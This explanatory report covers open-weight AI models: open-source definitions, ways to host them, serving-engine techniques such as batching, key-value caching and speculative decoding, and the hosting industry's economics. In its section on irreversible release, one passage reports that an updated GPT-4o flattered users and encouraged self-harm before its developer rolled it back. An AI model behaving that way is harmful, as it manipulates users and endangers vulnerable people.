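# Open-weight AI models in the cloud: hosting, fine-tuning, what users gain, and control after release

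## Open-weight models and the ways to run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, and Nvidia and Amazon in the United States, publish the weights of their models, which other people can then run, adapt and build products on. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that its developer or a chosen partner controls. Everyone else uses it through a service that the developer can monitor, change or switch off. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most organisations own, so an industry now rents out the machines and software to run them.

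### What a download contains

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers in it that are learned during training. A training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training use sample conversations and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

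Inference means running a trained model to get output. It doesn't change the weights, however many people use the model. The weights are a single set of numbers containing everything the model learned in training, from French grammar to a tendency to decline certain requests, so anyone who has the weights has all of it.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's instructions on the model's page there are to install a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, then enter a command with the model's name. This starts a server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so an application built for a closed model can often switch to K3 by changing the address it calls. The main difficulty is the hardware. Graphics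 processors in data centres commonly hold 80 gigabytes each, and K3's weights alone would need twenty of that size.

The user gets a working copy of the model and the technical means to alter it by further training. The developer usually doesn't release the original training data. The closest comparison in ordinary software is a compiled program without its source code. The comparison is loose, because people can change a model's behaviour substantially without seeing its training data.

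### Open weights are not open source

Most downloadable models are only open-weight because their releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Many people still call any downloadable model "open source".

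The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, has tried to define the stricter term. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", to study it, to modify it, and to share it. To exercise them, people need the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data themselves. A developer who cannot lawfully publish a dataset may describe it instead, but must say where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

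The Linux Foundation's scheme divides the question in two. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, use "completeness" for how many parts of a model's development the developer publishes, and "openness" for whether each part carries a licence without restrictions on use. They list 17 components and sort them into three cumulative classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documents, among them evaluation results and a summary of the data.
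- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

According to Le Hors in *MOT* (2026), a Class III release lets a user build a product and fine-tune the model, Class II lets the user check the developer's benchmark claims, and Class I lets the user audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model.

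White and colleagues warn against reading their classes as a gradient of openness. A restrictive licence on a single component disqualifies a release from any class that requires that component, and only completeness comes in degrees. Tse and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum. The Open Source Initiative suggests picturing its requirements as a bar laid across the three classes. Judging by the component lists, the bar sits somewhere between Class II and Class I, because the initiative's definition requires the data-processing code that White and colleagues reserve for Class I but accepts a description in place of the datasets.

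Three releases from 2026 show where the line falls.

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, released the weights of its model Inkling but little else. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights, here 41 billion, for each token. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, and its data document lists the sources only as public internet content, public repositories and unspecified third parties. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* adds that the last phase of training used text from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is too little information to build an equivalent system, so Inkling is not open source by the Initiative's definition, despite its permissive licence. It may not even reach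 Class III, depending on how strictly one reads the requirement for a data summary.

Kimi K3's licence lets people copy, modify and sell the model, with conditions. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Products above a certain size must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules. The newsletter Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The need for an agreement therefore mainly affects hosts. It also means K3 doesn't qualify as open source or for any class in the Linux Foundation's scheme, and Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" instead.

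The research institute Ai2 published Olmicro as a complete release on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, it comprises five models, their training data and code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Besides inspecting this material, a university group could repeat the pretraining of the smallest model with one thing changed and see what difference it made, because the run takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

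But the largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of K3's. Ai2 has larger fully open models. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron family. Near the frontier, though, developers usually publish only part of the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative's definition requires.

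The missing data limit how well outsiders can audit or reproduce a model. That matters less for most of what follows, because the weights are enough to run a model, retrain it or pass on an altered copy, whether for good purposes or bad ones.

### Four ways to run one

An organisation with its own servers can self-host a model by downloading the weights and running it there. If it lacks the hardware, it can rent machines from a cloud company and administer the model on them with the same software and commands, which also counts as self-hosting.

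It can also leave the work to a host, a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them. In a dedicated deployment, the host sets machines aside for one customer, who typically pays for machine time whether or not any requests arrive. In a shared service, many customers send requests to the same running copy and pay by the token. When K3's weights came out, seven providers were already selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 1.4 cents.

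| Way of running the model | Who holds the weights in use | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting on owned machines | The user | The user | The user |
| Self-hosting on rented machines | The user, on hardware a cloud company owns | The user; the cloud company controls the hardware underneath | The user |
| Dedicated deployment at a host | The host | The customer and the host's systems | The customer chooses a version; the host installs it |
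| Shared service priced by the token | The host | The customer, the host's systems and any marketplace in between | The host |
| For comparison: a closed model | The developer or its partner | The customer and whoever runs the service | The developer |

Here, a party "sees" a prompt if the readable text passes through systems it administers. Whether a company stores or looks at the text depends on its contract and technical safeguards.

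Day to day, using the shared service is almost the same as using a closed model, because in both cases the customer sends text to someone else's machine and gets text back. But a customer who is unhappy with the shared service's host can keep the same model by moving to a competitor or downloading it, while one who is unhappy with a closed model's developer has to change models.

Most downloads are of small models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, reports that among models of known size, those under one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1%. Download counts don't measure use, since one host's copy may serve thousands of customers. Still, the split is consistent with hardware limits, since few people can do much with a terabyte of weights at home. Of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's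 survey, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, more than named any other obstacle. Smaller models also score lower. In September 2026, the best model that fitted on one server was ten points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 below.

### A release cannot be taken back

A developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close it again afterwards. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) records that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, its next model after K3, on 23 October only as a service and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have altered the model, restricted it or decided not to release the weights. It lost those options when it published the weights on Hugging Face for "independent deployment", in the words of TechNode's *Moonshot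 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how releasing weights limits a developer's ability to correct a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues observe that fixes to open-weight models work only where people choose to install them.

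Release is irreversible, but a model's use can still be reduced if a hub deletes its page or hosts stop serving it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. For a model the size of K3, that would cut off nearly everyone who lacks a rack of graphics processors, but well-equipped organisations could still run existing copies.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anything the developer learns afterwards comes too late to act on fully. This does not settle whether a developer should publish. Delay also means losing research and products that people would otherwise have built. Permanence is part of what draws users to these models, and White and colleagues list the inability to rescind access among the properties of open models that bring benefits as well as risks.

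### Who publishes them, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026, Chinese companies lead in both the popularity and the capability of open-weight models. Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), found that most of the site's most popular open models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives, or altered versions, of Qwen alone. Z.AI, which makes the GLM series, is another leading Chinese developer. The main US developers are Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab. 华尔街见闻 reports that most US open releases above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models.

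Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

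Any such figure includes time spent waiting for a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days have passed since then without a better open model appearing. Lags at release have varied without an obvious trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index, and Hugging Face's survey gives two to five months. The choice of test makes a small difference, however. When K3.1 Pro launched as a service, Willison reported that it scored above Claude Fable 5.1 on a different Artificial Analysis index, but the two are level in Raschka's comparison.

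All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer. The overall figure also hides large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 came first on a test of building website interfaces but trailed Claude Fable 5 by a wide margin on professional knowledge work. Readers therefore can't infer the lag in a particular field, such as cybersecurity, from an overall lag of three months.

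## How a host runs one model for many customers

In a shared service, a program called a serving engine loads the weights onto a group of graphics processors and schedules every customer's requests on them. Two of the main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, began as university research projects in 2023. According to its documentation, SGLang now runs on more than 400,000 graphics processors and handles trillions of tokens a day. Much of an engine's work is reducing how many numbers it stores and moves, because memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic for most of the time a request is running.

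### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

An engine handles a request in two phases. The first, prefill, runs the whole prompt through the model. The engine has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process thousands of them in parallel, which is the kind of work graphics processors do best. Prefill produces the probabilities for the answer's first token and accounts for much of the wait before any text appears.

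The second phase, decode, writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model. This phase takes up most of a request's time and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, according to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM.

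The bottleneck is memory speed. On every pass, the chip has to fetch weights from its memory into its arithmetic units. When it decodes for a single customer, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, can fetch about 4.8 trillion bytes and do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 200 operations per byte. Decoding for one customer therefore uses about half a percent of its arithmetic capacity.

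An engine that decodes for 32 customers together can use one fetch of a weight to produce up to 32 tokens. This is called batching, and it can make a shared service cheap, but each customer's text arrives more slowly as the batch grows. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) reports tests of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling on eight Nvidia B200 processors, with prompts of 8,192 tokens. A customer alone on the machine got 171 tokens a second. The gap between tokens stayed under ten milliseconds with eight customers and reached tens of milliseconds with more than thirty. Hosts choose how many customers to batch together, which is one reason the same model runs at different speeds at different companies.

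### The key-value cache

Besides the weights, the engine has to keep a key-value cache for every conversation. In the attention layers of a language model, each token gets a key and a value, which are two lists of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much each one matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The engine computes them once and stores them in the cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

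For a model in which every layer attends to the whole text, the size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are attention computations that run side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 262,144 bytes for each token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 26 GB. Five such conversations would nearly fill the 141 GB of memory on an H200, not counting the model's weights.

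Model designers have reduced the memory needed per token. OPT, a model with 13 billion weights that Kwon and colleagues used as an example in 2023, needed 800 kilobytes per token, three times as much as the larger model above. Each attention head in OPT had its own keys and values, whereas in newer models several heads share them.

Many models from 2026 don't fit the simple formula. Inkling has 66 layers, but only 11 of them attend to the whole text, according to vLLM (2026). The other 55 attend only to a sliding window. Raschka gives the window as the last 512 tokens and lists 8 key-value heads in the full layers and 16 in the windowed ones. With a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, the full layers add 45,056 bytes of memory per token, while the windowed layers take 231 MB however long the text gets. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs about 4.7 GB, compared with 50 GB if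 all 66 layers stored every token.

Kimi K3 stores a compressed cache for 24 of its layers, which takes about 27 kilobytes per token on each processor, according to SGLang. Its linear-attention layers keep a state of fixed size. DeepSeek-V4.1 shrinks its cache further. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes an 8-bit cache of the last 128 positions in each layer, plus a compressed 4-bit record of older text that is shared between layers. After the first two layers, the model reads at most 512 entries of that record for each new token. Hosts therefore need to know a recent model's layer layout to estimate how much memory it requires, because the formula can overstate the cache by a factor of ten.

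### Keeping the batch full

Early servers put several requests in a batch and ran it until the last one finished. If one customer wanted 20 tokens and another 2,000, the first customer's place stayed empty for 1,980 passes while new requests queued. Continuous batching, which a research system called Orca introduced in 2022, removes finished requests and adds waiting ones after every pass. Kwon and colleagues found that vLLM, which uses continuous batching, could sustain up to 22 times the request rate of FasterTransformer, an Nvidia engine without it. Some of that gain came from better use of memory, so the figure overstates the effect of continuous batching alone.

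Cache memory limits how many requests fit in a batch. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so engines before vLLM reserved one continuous block of memory for the longest answer the model could give. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held actual data.

vLLM reduces wasted cache memory with paging, a technique from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default and can lie anywhere in memory. A table records where each sequence's blocks are. vLLM assigns a new block only when the last one is full, so a sequence wastes at most 15 places. If memory runs out partway through an answer, vLLM evicts all of one request's blocks and either copies them to the server's ordinary memory or recomputes them later.

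With paging, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as Orca and FasterTransformer at the same latency. The advantage was smaller in one test that used a 175-billion-weight model with plenty of spare memory and short requests, because arithmetic had become the limit. Paging also slows the attention step, because the chip has to look up scattered blocks. That step took 20% to 26% longer in vLLM than in FasterTransformer. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports prefill slowdowns of up to 37% and 42% in two widely used attention libraries. These figures are for attention alone, and a whole request slows down by less.

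Paging is now standard, and engineers now work on what the pages hold. In a model like Inkling, the windowed layers constantly write new entries and stop using old ones, while the full layers need theirs for the whole conversation. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang*, an account of engine work on long agent sessions, explains that the short-lived entries were pushing out the long-lived ones. SGLang's developers responded by freeing window pages as soon as they are no longer needed.

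### Fitting Inkling on real machines

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. It saves memory, and it also saves time because the chip fetches fewer bytes per token. In the 4-bit formats now in use, a small group of weights shares a scale factor, and each weight is one of sixteen values multiplied by that factor. The rounding can affect a model's answers, and how much depends on the method.

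All of Inkling's 975 billion weights have to be in memory, because any token may be routed to any of the model's experts, which are separate blocks of weights. The figures in the table come from multiplication and from the requirements in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The 8-bit row is based only on memory capacity, which is 288 GB for Nvidia's B300 and 141 GB for the H200.

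| Bits per weight | 975 billion weights take | Stated minimum memory | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,950 GB | 2 TB | 8 B300 or 16 H200 |
| 8 | 975 GB | Not stated | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
| 4 | 488 GB | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |

The actual 4-bit download is about 592 GB, according to Nvidia's *Inkling NVFP4*. Only the routed experts, which the model chooses between, are stored in 4 bits. The attention layers and the two experts that every token uses stay at 16 bits, and the scale factors also take up space.

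Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights frees memory for customers, though it doesn't reduce the number of processors in the table. Four B300s hold 1,152 GB. The 8-bit weights leave under 180 GB for caches, enough for fewer than 40 conversations of 100,000 tokens, while the 4-bit weights leave about 560 GB, enough for nearly 120. These are upper limits, since the engine also needs working space. Nvidia warns that its 4-bit setup can run out of memory at Inkling's full context length of about a million tokens unless the operator sets the cache size by hand.

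Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token. Each weight used takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 82 billion operations, plus those for attention. Using all the weights for every token would take about 24 times as much arithmetic.

The benefit of 4-bit weights also depends on the chip. A B300 can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. The older H200 can't, so vLLM's *thinkingmachines/Inkling*, a set of instructions for running the model, has the chip expand the experts' weights to 16 bits just before multiplying. On the H200, 4-bit weights therefore save memory but don't reduce the arithmetic.

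Developers increasingly plan for quantisation during training. Moonshot trained K3's experts for 4-bit storage from the supervised fine-tuning stage onwards, so the model's download averages only about 4.5 bits per weight. Engines can also quantise the cache, and LMSYS reports that 8-bit keys and values roughly double the number of tokens that fit. SGLang converts the values back to 16 bits before using them, to protect accuracy.

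### Spreading experts over many chips

A model too large for one chip has to be split across several. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip a slice of every layer, and the chips combine their partial results. They have to exchange data many times for every token, so the method works best among a few chips with very fast connections.

Batching also helps less with mixture-of-experts models. Inkling sends each token to 6 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so each expert processes one token in 43 on average. If the choices were evenly spread, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 136 different experts, most of them for a single token. The chip would fetch over half of the layer's routed weights and do very little computation with each. An H200 needs about 200 tokens per expert before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights from memory. To reach that number for every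 expert, a host would need to decode for about 8,500 customers at once, and one small group of processors doesn't have enough memory for that many customers' caches.

Expert parallelism divides a model's experts among many chips, which then serve all their customers together. Each chip keeps a few whole experts, and the engine sends each token's intermediate numbers to the chips that hold the experts it needs, then collects the results. On 64 chips, each would hold only four of Inkling's routed experts per layer. It would fetch those four once for tokens from the entire cluster and have more memory left for caches. However, this method creates heavy network traffic, and a popular expert can delay everyone else. vLLM (2026) describes running DeepSeek's models this way, with 4-bit expert weights to use the faster low-precision arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200.

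A small user can't easily copy this because the arrangement needs thousands of simultaneous requests as well as the machines. This gives large hosts an advantage with models like Inkling and K3 that they wouldn't have with a small model that runs on a single chip.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that is otherwise idle during decode. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) pairs the large model with a much smaller one. The small model drafts a few tokens, one after another. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, as it would process a short prompt, and the engine keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. The large model also adds one token of its own, so each pass produces at least one token even if the whole draft is rejected.

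The rule for accepting tokens keeps the output statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone. Suppose the small model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Because A's probability is too high in the small model, the engine accepts a drafted A only 75% of the time (0.6 divided by 0.8) and otherwise replaces it with B. It always accepts a drafted B. A then comes out with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and B with 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as in the large model. With more than two tokens, the engine draws the replacement from those whose probability is lower in the small model than in the large one, in proportion to the difference.

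If a draft has γ tokens and each has an independent chance α of being accepted, one pass of the large model yields (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With α at 0.8 and five drafted tokens, that is 3.69 tokens, but the method also does 1.63 times as much arithmetic because the work on rejected tokens is discarded. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights. Replacing the small model with a table of which word tends to follow which still made translation 1.25 times faster.

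Developers now often build the drafting part into the model. Inkling comes with eight extra layers that draft eight tokens in a chain. On four GB200 processors, the vLLM team measured 140 tokens a second per user without drafting and 380 with it. Each pass yielded 4.5 tokens on average, which implies an acceptance rate of about 81% by the formula above. The speed-up was 2.7 times rather than 4.5 because drafting and checking also take time.

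The method depends on spare arithmetic capacity, so the benefit should shrink as a host fills its batches. The output is identical to the large model's only if the engine follows the exact acceptance rule. SGLang offers the exact rule as an option for Inkling, and LMSYS contrasts it with looser acceptance thresholds, which only approximate the large model's choices.

### Reusing shared beginnings

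Two requests that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that part, so the engine can compute them once and skip most of the prefill the next time. *SGLang* (2023) organises the stored caches as a tree, in which requests share a branch until their tokens first differ. When memory fills up, the engine deletes the ends of the least recently used branches, so the beginnings that requests share stay in memory.

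On the paper's test tasks, the engine found between 50% and 99% of prompt tokens already in the cache. Throughput was up to 6.4 times that of earlier systems, partly because of other improvements in SGLang. Conversations with long answers gained almost nothing, because decoding took most of the time. In a month of real use on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the hit rates for two models were 52% and 74%, and the second model's first token arrived 1.7 times sooner on average. When there was nothing to reuse, managing the tree took only 0.2 seconds out of 74, so operators have little reason to turn caching off.

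The match has to be exact from the first token, because each key and value depends on everything before it. Nvidia's *Streaming Tokens and Tools* gives an example with a 52,000-token prompt. The first token arrived after 168 milliseconds when the beginning of the prompt stayed the same between sessions, but after 912 milliseconds when the client program put a header that changed with every session at the top. An application developer can lose most of the benefit by starting each prompt with the current time.

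### Why agents depend on the cache

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task. A coding agent might ask the model what to do, run the command it suggests, and call the model again with the result. Every call resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole history. If each step adds a similar amount of text, doubling the number of steps in a long session roughly quadruples the total text sent to the model.

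*Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) traces a session of 42 calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's service read 891,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 76,000 new ones to it. Without reuse, it would have had to prefill all of them, about 967,000 tokens. Dhanani and Kosec, who work on Nvidia's Dynamo software, note that teams running open models on their own processors don't get this level of reuse automatically.

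The host must first route each request to the copy of the model that holds the session's cache. If it spreads requests evenly over ten copies, the next call in a session has a one in ten chance of reaching the right one. Dynamo therefore keeps an index of which machine holds which cache blocks, and weighs the work of recomputing a missing cache against how busy each machine is. Cloudflare has customers send a header that directs a session back to the same copy. SGLang added a similar rule in 2026, with a correction to keep popular sessions from piling up on one chip.

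An agent's session may also send nothing for 2 to 30 seconds while a test suite runs or a website loads. A busy engine that deletes the least recently used caches first may delete the session's history just before it is needed. Engines now copy caches to the server's ordinary memory, then to disk or to storage that other machines can reach. SGLang (2025) reports that its version achieved up to six times the throughput and an 84% shorter wait for the first token, presumably in favourable cases.

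Some of the stored text won't be used again. Dhanani and Kosec estimate that private reasoning makes up about 40% of the tokens a reasoning model writes, and it is usually dropped once the model has finished that line of thought. Helper agents started by a main agent also leave caches behind. An engine that ranks stored text only by recency can't distinguish these leftovers from the instructions that every call reuses, so Dynamo lets the agent software assign priorities to requests.

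Caching saves enough that some hosts list a lower price for cached input tokens. Doubleword, for example, charges $1.20 per million input tokens for Inkling and $0.20 per million for those already in the cache.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a chip. If someone submits a 100,000-token document, the prefill can delay the next token for every other customer in the batch. A host that promises steady speed would have to leave capacity unused to absorb such delays. Instead, it can run prefill on one set of processors, send the finished cache over a fast network to another set, and decode there. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that this could cut the cost of a query by up to a factor of 7.4 while still meeting targets for response time.

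Both main engines now support running prefill and decode on separate processors, but cache reuse has made this less useful. Nvidia tested Inkling on eight GB300 processors with a recorded agent workload of 3,541 requests. The median prompt was 64,000 tokens and the median answer 400, and 90% of the prompt text was already in the cache. When prefill and decode shared all eight processors, each processor produced 192 tokens a second, and the median wait for the first token was 361 milliseconds. With four processors for each phase, the figures were 144 tokens and 1,305 milliseconds. Prefill needed only about 5% of the processing time, so reserving half the processors for it wasted capacity.

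That result applies to sessions that mostly repeat earlier text. Together AI, a host, describes a harder mix, in which some customers send entirely new prompts of over 100,000 tokens while others continue long conversations. Separating prefill from other work can help more there, because there is more prefill to delay that work.

Moving caches between machines can also go wrong without any visible failure. SemiAnalysis describes a fault in SGLang that put some of the cache in the wrong positions when the two sets of machines divided the model differently and part of the prompt was already cached. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found 2 of 128 hidden facts before the repair and all 128 after it. A speed test alone would not have caught the fault, since the engine kept producing text at full speed.

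## The companies that host open-weight models

Some firms in the hosting business do the whole job themselves, and others supply part of it.

| Kind of firm | Examples | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent host | Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal, DeepInfra | Tokens or machine time, with the serving software installed and maintained |
| General cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | The same, alongside storage, databases and closed models |
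| Chip maker with its own service | Cerebras | Tokens generated on its own processors |
| Machine-rental company | CoreWeave, Lambda | Hours on processors, on which the customer installs the software |
| Router | OpenRouter, Vercel's AI Gateway | One account and one address for many hosts and developers |
| Model developer | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI | Tokens from its own models |

A customer's payment can be split among several of these firms. When a start-up buys Kimi K3 tokens through OpenRouter, OpenRouter passes the request and most of the money to a host. The host may run K3 on processors rented from CoreWeave, which bought them from Nvidia. According to Sacra's *Together AI*, a profile from a firm that estimates private companies' finances, Together AI has historically rented machines from CoreWeave and Lambda. It also rents clusters to customers, so it competes with its suppliers.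 Moonshot, which developed K3, also competes with the companies that host it.

General cloud providers offered closed models before they began hosting open-weight ones. Amazon's Bedrock service is now among at least 16 providers based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Routers such as OpenRouter don't need their own processors, but they influence which host gets the work. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for $7.5 billion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

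### What is open in an "open-source AI cloud"

News reports often call Together AI and its rivals open-source AI clouds. The phrase describes the models they host better than their own systems. The models are open-weight, though few are open source in the strict sense. The serving engine is often vLLM or SGLang, or a modified copy of one. Some other parts are public too, including FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention written by Together AI's chief scientist, Tri Dao.

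The host usually owns the rest, including the software that assigns requests to machines, the billing and monitoring, and many of the changes that make its service faster than a plain installation. One such change is Together AI's ATLAS, a form of speculative decoding in which the small drafting model keeps adapting to the requests customers send. SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026) reports the company's claim that ATLAS can speed up some workloads by 400%.

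A customer who leaves a host can therefore take the model but not the host's optimizations for running it, so the same weights may run more slowly or cost more elsewhere.

### Tokens sold and machines rented

Hosts have two main sources of revenue. They sell tokens from shared services, and they rent out machines by the minute or hour.

Customers who rent processors by the hour pay for idle time, but Together AI bears that cost when it sells tokens. Sacra lists Together AI's price for an Nvidia H200 at $3.15 to $3.79 an hour, depending on how long the customer commits. A customer who rents eight at the lowest price pays about $605 a day, however little they use them. If Together AI uses those eight processors to sell tokens instead, it earns nothing while no requests arrive. To bring in the same revenue, it has to earn twice as much per busy hour from a machine in use half the time as from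 one in constant use. Together AI fills some of the idle time with a batch service, which accepts files of up to 50,000 requests at half the usual price and aims to return the answers within 24 hours.

Sacra estimates that token sales bring in 30% to 40% of Together AI's revenue and machine rental brings in the rest. Customers use the rented machines for training, fine-tuning and serving models, so the company's total revenue is a poor measure of demand for open-weight inference. Baseten also charges either for use of open models or for processor time, according to Sacra.

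The revenue totals are partly estimates. Sacra puts Together AI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) at about $618 million at the end of 2025 and $1 billion in February 2026. It estimates Baseten's at $200 million in December 2025 and $600 million in March 2026. Together AI said that its annual bookings passed $1.15 billion in the second quarter. Bookings are signed contracts, some of which customers may not yet have paid for.

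### What investors have paid

Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks have raised more than $7 billion in total since September 2025. The first figures for Baseten in the table come from Fortune (2025), and those for its next two rounds come from company announcements. Faisal (2026), in *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*, covers its latest round. Latham & Watkins (2026), Together AI's law firm, confirms that company's figures. Dina (2026), in *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*, covers Fireworks.

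| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Nvidia named as an investor in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Baseten | $150 million | $2.15 billion | Not stated |
| January 2026 | Baseten | $300 million | $5 billion | Yes |
| June 2026 | Baseten | $1.5 billion | $11 billion and $13 billion | No |
| July 2026 | Together AI | $800 million | $8.3 billion | Yes |
| July 2026 | Fireworks | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion | Yes |
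| December 2026 | Baseten | $3 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | Yes |

Baseten's last two funding rounds each have two valuations because investors bought shares at two prices. Headlines use the higher valuation. *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that venture firms have been using this structure to push up the valuations of AI start-ups. Even at the lower price, Baseten's value rose twelvefold in fifteen months.

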